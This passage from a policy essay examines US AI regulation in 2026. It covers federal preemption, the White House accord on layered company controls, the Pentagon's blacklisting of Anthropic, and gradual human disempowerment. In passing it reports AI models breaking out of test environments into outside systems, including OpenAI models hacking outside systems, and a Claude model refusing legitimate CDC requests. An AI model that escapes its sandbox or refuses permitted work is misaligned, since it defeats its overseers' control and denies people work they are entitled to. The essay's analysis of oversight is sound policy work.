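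| **Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft)** | State laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws, common-law claims | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office shows that the draft closely follows California's law, with the same revenue threshold, compulsory safety frameworks and reporting deadlines. Large developers would also have to hire private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department's CAISI, to audit them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these audits would happen twice a year. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

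The draft is stricter than the state laws in one important respect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Unlike SB 53, it would almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The audits rest on a more debatable standard, under which a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $500 billion in benefits, with a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. Economists would recognise this as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it avoids the impossible demand for proof of harmlessness that Thierer attributes to the precautionary principle. But it would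 be much easier to meet than Mill's test of consent, because it lets a company impose a 1 percent risk of disaster on people who never agreed to it if others gain enough.

The draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. A state could no longer enforce its own version, though its attorney general could enforce the federal one and ask to see companies' confidential reports. Trahan's office argues that this prevents the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure". That protection may be weaker than it sounds, because a federal case could freeze a state's lawsuit, according to the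 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The commerce secretary could also update key definitions, so a secretary who disliked the law could narrow it, and states could not fill the gap.

The draft would not block California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the lawsuit relies on general laws. The draft would end a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another law on labelling AI-generated images, audio and video.

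The compromise satisfied neither side. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it turned the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". A federal floor would let states add stricter rules, as Amodei wants, but a ceiling would not. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House, on the other side, had been sceptical of anything imposing strict requirements on companies.

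The three-year limit was supposed to reassure critics by forcing Congress to revisit the subject, but a precedent suggests that they should not rely on it. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then repeatedly extended it and made it permanent in 2016.

### One market or fifty experiments

Preemption divides people who want limited government more sharply than most AI questions, because both sides can appeal to the Constitution. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the American federal system was always compatible with a national market in technology, and warns of an onslaught of confusing state rules. History partly supports this argument, since the framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce largely because states had been obstructing one another's trade.

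Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) called for Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national framework. In the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londoño is more concerned with how demanding the federal law would be. He favours a light-touch law and expects Trump to veto anything much heavier.

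The opposing tradition distrusts any single rule-maker, even a friendly one. If Congress makes a mistake, the whole country has to live with it, and a company that wants a favour needs to capture only one agency. Separate states can try different rules and copy whatever works. Justice Louis Brandeis famously wrote in 1932 that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for new policies. The case is awkward for libertarians who quote him, because he was dissenting from a decision to strike down Oklahoma's licence requirement for selling ice, which protected existing ice companies from competition. State experiments can create the barriers to entry that Stigler described.

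Hayek offered limited-government writers a better reason to like federalism. In a 1939 essay on federations of states, he argued that a member state cannot regulate very heavily when people and capital are free to leave. The central government will also find it hard to regulate, because regions with different interests will not agree. The result would be less government at both levels.

This works less well for AI than for factories. A company that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin still has to obey California's AI law if it wants to offer its models to Californians, and few companies would give up 39 million customers. So California can in effect set a rule for developers in Texas, whose voters have no say in Sacramento. This is the best limited-government argument for preemption. It applies mainly to laws about how companies build models, since one model serves the whole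 country. A state's rule about how its own landlords or hospitals use AI has much less effect elsewhere.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a study of when preemption makes sense. It found that the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, a national industry in which the federal government was building special expertise. But it found that no single state was close to setting policy for the whole AI industry, and that state experiments with transparency might still be useful for a while.

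State frontier-safety laws differ little so far, since New York's amended law closely follows California's. If each state law cost a developer $1 million a year, the three that exist would take 0.6 percent of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. Fifty would take 10 percent, so the complaint about a patchwork could become serious if many more states passed laws with different requirements. The draft Great American AI Act would end this modest duplication, but it would do little for a hospital chain or an employer that wants one national rule, because it leaves in place state laws on the use of AI, which differ much more. Colorado, for instance, passed a sweeping law in 2024 on AI in important decisions about people, and other states declined to follow it.

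### When nothing replaces state law

Some supporters of preemption do not want a federal standard. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a political fund that AI investors and executives have financed. In BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, he argues that existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough, and that companies should move fast and settle problems in court later. His position is close to Thierer's, and it is coherent as long as victims can still sue.

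Whether such a policy favours particular firms depends on which laws it removes. SB 53 burdens almost only the largest developers, so overriding it without a replacement would help almost no one else. California's law on training data applies to developers of any size, and repealing it would help a two-person start-up at least as much as OpenAI. A blanket moratorium covers both kinds of law, which lets the largest companies present their own relief as help for small ones.

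A federal override would also give the AI industry an unusual privilege. State legislators could still pass new rules for human lenders, but not rules aimed at lending by AI, even if the AI caused problems that humans don't. A neutral deregulator would remove bad rules in every sector rather than forbid good and bad rules alike in one.

Defenders of the moratorium can point to airlines. When Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, it also barred states from regulating them so that they could not undo the reform. But federal officials continued to regulate airline safety, whereas the moratorium would have removed state safety rules for AI without replacing them with federal ones.

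American mortgage lending shows what can go wrong when a federal regulator overrides state laws. In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory loans, while many of their competitors still had to obey them. Ding, Quercia, Reid and White (2012) compared the two groups in states with strong laws and found that default risk rose more for several types of loan made by the exempt banks. The subprime boom had many causes, and the study cannot show that the exemption was a major one. Still, the regulator had promised that its own standards would be adequate, and the exemption gave national banks an advantage unrelated to serving customers better.

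The Constitution may also prevent Congress from simply forbidding states to regulate AI. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalise sports betting. The court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A moratorium could probably survive if Congress wrote it as a right of developers to build AI without state interference, because the court explained the Airline Deregulation Act as giving airlines a similar right.

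The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market group, supports preemption but faults the White House's recommendations for justifying it by competition with other countries while overlooking competition among American companies. A government focused mainly on beating China may be content with two or three national champions, and limited-government supporters of preemption would then have helped to protect those companies.

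### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new official name for AI in general, not for the superhuman systems that Sanders wants to ban.

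Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
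3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three, receives their reports and ensures that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The one-page text creates no legal duties, but it acknowledges that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

The design is sensible, and unlike a power to block releases, it covers training. This matters because Anthropic alone has reported four cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems from test environments. But three of the four layers are inside the company, and the company would presumably choose the auditor, so the people who learn of problems may have reasons to tolerate them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months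 before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second layer of staff would not have helped if managers had ignored it too. An independent board committee might have helped, but at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors.

The people who agreed to the accord interpreted it very differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu judges that it makes self-regulation the government's official response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump's comparison is a poor one, since a constitution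 restrains a government mainly because courts and voters can enforce it.

Someone who wants limited government could still prefer the accord to a licensing agency, because the accord costs taxpayers almost nothing, leaves small companies alone and can change quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced embedded evaluators within two months, although Anthropic had promised them before the accord existed.

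The promises may also have more legal force than Trump intended. If a company tells the public that it has four layers of control and it doesn't, a state can sue it for deception, as California has sued OpenAI over its earlier assurances. Preemption could weaken this remedy. A draft of the December 2025 order would have had the Federal Trade Commission explain how federal law overrides state deception statutes that apply to AI. The signed version was narrower, dealing with state laws that make models alter truthful answers. If the administration had kept the draft's wording and the courts had accepted that preemption theory, the order would have undermined states' main way to hold companies to voluntary promises.

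The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disputes that the administration is deregulating. It argues that Trump has taken control of the release of powerful models through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. Formally, this is wrong, because companies give the government early access voluntarily under Trump's June order. But a company that sells to the government, needs its export permits and fears its displeasure may not feel free to refuse a request. By Hayek's standard, such informal power is worse than a published licensing law, and it is harder to challenge in court.

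### Whether companies kept their promises of 2023

The White House has tried voluntary commitments before, when President Joe Biden obtained them from seven companies in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
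|---|---|---|
| **First signatories** | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Musk's AI company |
| **Main focus** | Testing before release | Controls during training and deployment |
| **Outside check** | Independent experts take part in testing | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| **Role for the board** | None | An independent committee oversees the whole system |
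| **Information for the public** | Reports on the abilities and limits of major new models | None among the four layers |
| **Future law** | Commitments last until similar regulations take effect | Law may eventually make sense |

The 2026 accord is better than the 2023 commitments on supervision inside the company but worse on disclosure to outsiders. The weaker disclosure matters because most of what anyone knows about the 2023 commitments comes from public disclosures.

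Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) used those disclosures to score sixteen companies that had eventually signed the 2023 commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero. The scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get no credit, though its promise would still be of little use to outsiders, who could not check it.

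Companies have also interpreted the commitments loosely, and Google decided for itself when its promise applied. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report, calling the release experimental. It partly kept the promise by publishing a short report about three weeks later.

The 2023 commitments were of some use. Outside testing before release was unusual at the time and is now common among the leading developers, although competition for customers and the threat of legislation also encouraged it. The commitments worked best where a company's reputation depended on a visible act. They worked worst where outsiders could not see a failure, which is the case for much of the 2026 accord.

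### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. No federal law preempts state AI laws or makes the accord's voluntary measures for companies mandatory.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. House leaders disagree on whether Congress should act. In NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, who is likely to replace him, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately".

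Jeffries will not be able to do much on his own. A Senate minority of 41 can block most bills, so Democrats can stop preemption they dislike. Trump can veto regulation he dislikes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Institute for Law & AI had already concluded in late 2025 that a new moratorium would have no realistic chance without substantive federal policy alongside it. After the elections, Democrats who rejected the Great American AI Act when they were in the minority have no reason to accept it without stronger duties or a federal floor, but Londoño expects a veto if those duties become too heavy.

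Delay hurts one side more than the other, because state laws remain in force while Congress fails to agree. New York's begins to apply on 1 January. Each new state law with its own requirements makes a single federal rule more valuable to the companies, which may then press Trump to accept terms he would refuse today.

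## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the protection of civil liberties

Four days before Dario Amodei signed the White House accord, Anthropic lost a court case against the same administration. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each attack. Limited-government writers often predict that officials will use any power over AI for purposes that legislators never intended. The dispute is a good test of that prediction, although the department's powers came from laws on government purchasing, not AI.

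### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive hacking and some intelligence collection.

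That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and indispensable to it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

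The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. This would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Three days after the announcement, Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the label. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

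### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the label** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Whose sabotage counts** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Also at issue** | Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Nothing further |
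| **First ruling** | 26 March: Lin suspended the label and both bans | 8 April: three appeal judges left the label in force |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: Anthropic won | 25 September: Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on the officials' own words, such as the statement in Michael's memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that it should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

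The government's account of the danger changed over the course of the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it cannot access or alter a model once the military has installed it. The department then argued that the company might secretly sabotage a future version.

The appeal judges in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other label. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the label reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according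 to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026).

The broader wording of the 2018 law may explain part of the difference, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors supply for them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because since 2018 it has overturned several rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending on 20 November.

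### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, not an unelected executive like Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the case more carefully. Thayer accepts that courts should review national-security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

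The department also had practical reasons to worry. Michael says Anthropic suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which would work poorly during an attack. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeal judges were troubled by how unpredictable AI models are. But this unpredictability is a reason for caution about every supplier, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind.

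These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Lin wrote in March that it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. A supplier has no veto over a customer who can easily replace it. That would be less true if one company's models were far ahead of the rest. The government did keep seeking access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, while the lawsuits continued. Even then, the democratic argument would support a law about what military suppliers must provide, but not a ban on a boot maker using Claude.

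Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, called Hegseth's order "attempted corporate murder". In his essay *Clawed* (2026), he granted that the Pentagon could reasonably dislike a private company's limits on military policy and could cancel the contract. He objected to the government trying to ruin a company for refusing its terms, because no business would then be secure in its property. Ball also joined a brief supporting Anthropic with Fathom and others, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

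Most organised supporters of limited government sided with Anthropic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) also carries the names of the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington court, whose docket lists only one outside brief for the government, Thayer's.

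The Electronic Frontier Foundation, however, argued in March that people's privacy should not depend on negotiations between the government and a few powerful companies. The civil-liberties case and the government's case both imply that legislators should decide what the military may do with AI, but they differ about what should happen until Congress acts. The government would allow any use that existing law allows, while Anthropic would refuse to help with some of those uses.

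Contract limits are also weaker than either side's rhetoric suggests. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military terms and could not see how the department used Claude. The company would have had to rely on the department to comply or on an insider to report a breach. The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban, and soon said that the contract barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. If so, the department accepted a limit from OpenAI much like one it had refused from Anthropic.

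### Did officials misuse their power?

The case supports the prediction about misuse, though less conclusively than Anthropic's supporters suggest. Congress passed the older law because it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with military technology, and the department's 2012 instructions describe the threat as spies, terrorists and other hostile groups. Hegseth used the law against an American company that his department had cleared for classified work. Lin found that he did so to make an example of a critic. But a higher court has rejected the retaliation claim against the parallel label, so the motive remains in dispute.

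The United States had no AI regulator when officials put pressure on Anthropic. They used purchasing law and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Refusing to create a licensing agency would therefore not protect AI companies from political pressure, because a government that spends as much as the American one has other ways to apply it.

A regulator would still add to those means. With the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, a commerce secretary might be able to get a company to change its contract terms just by mentioning a suspension. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, but a start-up in its position would probably have signed.

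### Who can restrain the government's own use of AI

Several institutions can limit what the state does with AI, but each has serious gaps.

| Institution | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| **Courts and warrants** | Require good evidence before a search; order an agency to stop | Help people who cannot prove that an agency watched them |
| **Congress** | Ban a use, withhold money, demand testimony, refuse to confirm officials | Pass a ban over a veto without two-thirds of both chambers |
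| **Inspectors general** | Read an agency's internal records and report abuses to Congress | Order the agency to change anything |
| **Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** | Examine secret counterterrorism programmes and publish advice | Stop a programme, or review surveillance unrelated to terrorism |
| **Freedom of Information Act** | Let anyone request an agency's records and sue to get them | Force the release of properly classified records or reach a company's own files |

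Courts are the strongest of these in principle, but secrecy often prevents them from hearing cases. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages, which only the government knew. Courts are an even weaker check on autonomous weapons, because judges almost never review decisions made in battle. No federal statute bans such weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change it.

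Judges often justify staying out of such disputes by pointing to Congress's power over money and appointments. A Lawfare article on war powers argues that this restraint has not produced a healthy contest between the branches. Members of Congress also learn about secret programmes mainly from the agencies that run them.

The two watchdogs inside the executive branch can do their work only as long as the president tolerates them. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also block an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, though Congress must be told.

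The oversight board, which Congress created to examine this kind of surveillance, is in worse condition. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican. A judge held two of the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July, and the board still had no quorum at the start of 2026. Staff can continue some work without a quorum, but the board cannot open a new investigation or issue a formal report. It had therefore stopped doing its main job before the Pentagon and Anthropic began to argue about surveillance.

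### Data that agencies buy

The phrase "all lawful uses" covers more surveillance than most people would expect. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get records of a phone's past locations from a phone company. But apps also collect locations, and brokers sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate in 2021 that it bought such data and did not believe that *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether agencies need a warrant to buy this data. A report that the director of national intelligence declassified in 2023 warned that purchased data could reveal intimate facts about nearly everyone.

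The expense of analyzing the data once gave people some protection. No agency could afford mass surveillance, so Congress never had to forbid it. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to work out from a phone's movements where its owner lives, works and worships. Doing this for 10 million people would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year. If an AI model could do it for ten cents a person, the total would be $1 million. The half hour and the ten cents are only illustrations, but they show why Amodei thought the law had not kept up with AI.

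Congress could close the gap by requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying any data that they would need a warrant to demand. The House passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. Opponents correctly argued that foreign governments and private companies could still buy data that American investigators could not, but a foreign government cannot arrest an American in the United States. The bill would also protect privacy more than any supplier's terms of service, since it would bind agencies whichever model they used.

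### Designing a regulator that is hard to abuse

The dispute offers some practical lessons for anyone who wants an AI regulator but fears what a hostile administration might do with it.

The contrast between an "adversary" and "any person" shows how much a few words can matter. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the Washington ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). An AI law should let officials restrict a model only for specified dangers that tests have found in it. It should also expressly forbid them to consider the developer's politics, public statements or terms for government customers. An official could still invent a technical excuse, but would have to defend it with test results that other experts could check.

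An agency that buys AI should not also decide whether suppliers may operate, because it wants them to accept its terms. The Pentagon could have resolved the dispute in the ordinary way by ending the contract. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that it chose a rarely used security law over the usual procurement channels. Giving the power to another department would only partly help. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the commerce secretary, but offices in the Commerce Department were among those that removed Claude after Trump's order. An independent commission would be further from the president, but the oversight board's experience suggests that its independence may not last if the president can remove its members.

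Judge Lin suspended the label and both bans 17 days after Anthropic sued. The Washington court took 200 days to decide its case. The Pentagon had given its staff 180 days from early March to remove Claude, so a victory there would have come after the deadline. When the court refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed military needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. That comparison leaves out the other companies that might keep quiet after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

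Congress could require a hearing before any restriction took effect, with a short exception for emergencies, and a court decision within weeks. It should also tell judges to examine the evidence themselves. The government's lawyers argued in Washington that deference to the secretary's security judgement was at its "apex", according to Law&Crime. A regulator that called every AI risk a matter of national security could claim the same deference. The older supply-chain law also contains a clause that appears to bar court review when the government limits what it discloses. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around that clause, but an AI law should not include a similar one.

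Fuller review by judges carries a risk because they know less about AI than a good regulator would, and wrongly lifting a restriction could allow the release of a dangerous model. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping an emergency order in force for a week or two while a judge heard from independent experts. Companies would have to accept the delay, and officials would have to present their evidence quickly.

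Hegseth's label had no end date, so Anthropic had to persuade someone to remove it. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders are better, because the secretary would have to make new findings to renew them. The regulator's own powers should also expire after a few years unless Congress votes to keep them. This protection is limited, because Congress may keep renewing the powers, as it has with Section 702. That law, passed in 2008 and renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including Americans' messages to them. Still, each deadline gave opponents a chance to demand changes. The 2024 renewal tightened the rules for FBI searches of the data, but also widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help.

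## Whether markets would leave people in control of the economy and institutions

Courts, warrants and expiry dates can restrain officials who abuse their power over AI, but they would do much less to help people who lost influence because they were no longer needed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through ordinary commerce and politics, without a rebellious AI, a dictator or even a broken law. The argument is awkward for supporters of deregulation, who usually count on markets to keep power dispersed.

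### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. A company needs staff, so it has to pay them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep most of them healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Cultures need people too, since a song or a belief survives only if someone passes it on.

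If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, employers would no longer need people to do it. Competition would then reward whoever relied on people least. If one insurer pays a person $12 to judge each claim and another uses an AI system that costs 50 cents per claim, the first will lose customers until it copies the second, even if its managers prefer human judgement. Armies, ministries and newspapers would face similar pressure. People would hand over decisions one at a time, usually for sensible reasons.

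Losses in one area would then worsen losses in the others. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend more on lobbying and persuasion, and the resulting favorable laws would make them richer still. People who had lost their wages could ask the government for money, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution places the whole burden on the state, which would by then have less reason to respond to them. In the worst case, people could no longer obtain enough resources to feed themselves.

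Gradual loss of control differs from the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which an AI system turns on its makers. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* stresses that people could lose control even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power. It also differs from a company or government seizing power, because a seizure has a culprit whom soldiers, judges or rivals might stop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it must happen as AI enters the economy. Evaluators could therefore miss the problem even if they found that every model was obedient.

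An academic critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people steadily lose power. This assumption is a weakness, since millions of unemployed voters might well interrupt that progress. But they would have to act fairly early, because strikes only give workers leverage while their labor is still needed.

### A government that lives on AI profits

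Taxation is the clearest example. In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of American federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 percent. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when that balance reverses, and compare a state in that position to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens' work.

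Consider an invented country with 10 million workers, which taxes wages at 30 percent and AI companies' profits at 20 percent.

| | Before AI does most work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | $600 billion | $150 billion |
| AI companies' profits | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Tax from wages | $180 billion | $45 billion |
| Tax from AI profits | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| Share of this revenue from wages | 90% | 18% |

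The treasury is better off, with $245 billion instead of $200 billion, but its incentives have changed. Suppose a $12 billion training programme raises wages by 10 percent. It would once have brought in $18 billion in extra tax, but now brings in $4.5 billion. Suppose the same money, spent on power stations for data centres, raises AI profits by 10 percent. That would once have brought in $2 billion in extra tax, but now brings in $20 billion. Even a finance minister with no ill will towards workers would be tempted to move the money from training to power stations.

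Bargaining power also shifts from workers to AI companies. A month-long general strike would once have cost the treasury about $15 billion in wage tax, and would now cost it less than $4 billion. If three equal companies earn all the AI profits, one that threatens to leave puts 27 percent of the treasury's revenue at risk, up from 3 percent.

None of this takes away anyone's vote, and the evidence from oil-producing countries is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a democracy with strong institutions might survive the change in its tax base. But a government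 with capable enough AI might not need people to staff its police and army, as even oil-rich rulers do.

### When every step is voluntary

In the insurance example, nobody forces the customers to switch or the managers to automate. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." If he was right, people who lose their influence through a series of fair trades have suffered no injustice, however badly off they end up.

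Mill's harm principle offers little protection to people who lose out to competitors. He accepted that someone who wins a job or a customer hurts the loser, but held that society owes the loser no protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Prices would still work as Hayek described, though perhaps not for most people's benefit, because they reflect what people want only in proportion to what they can spend. If the owner of a data centre outbids a town for electricity, the price rises and the town uses less, as the users of tin do in Hayek's example when tin becomes scarcer.

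Nozick did recognise a limit on property rights that could apply here. He held that people may not acquire property in a way that leaves others worse off than if it had stayed in common use, so no one may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. A libertarian could argue that a few companies which own all the productive AI are in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies built their models rather than finding them. But they trained the models largely on other people's writing, so their claim to own them is less simple than an inventor's.

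### Ownership, competition and past automation

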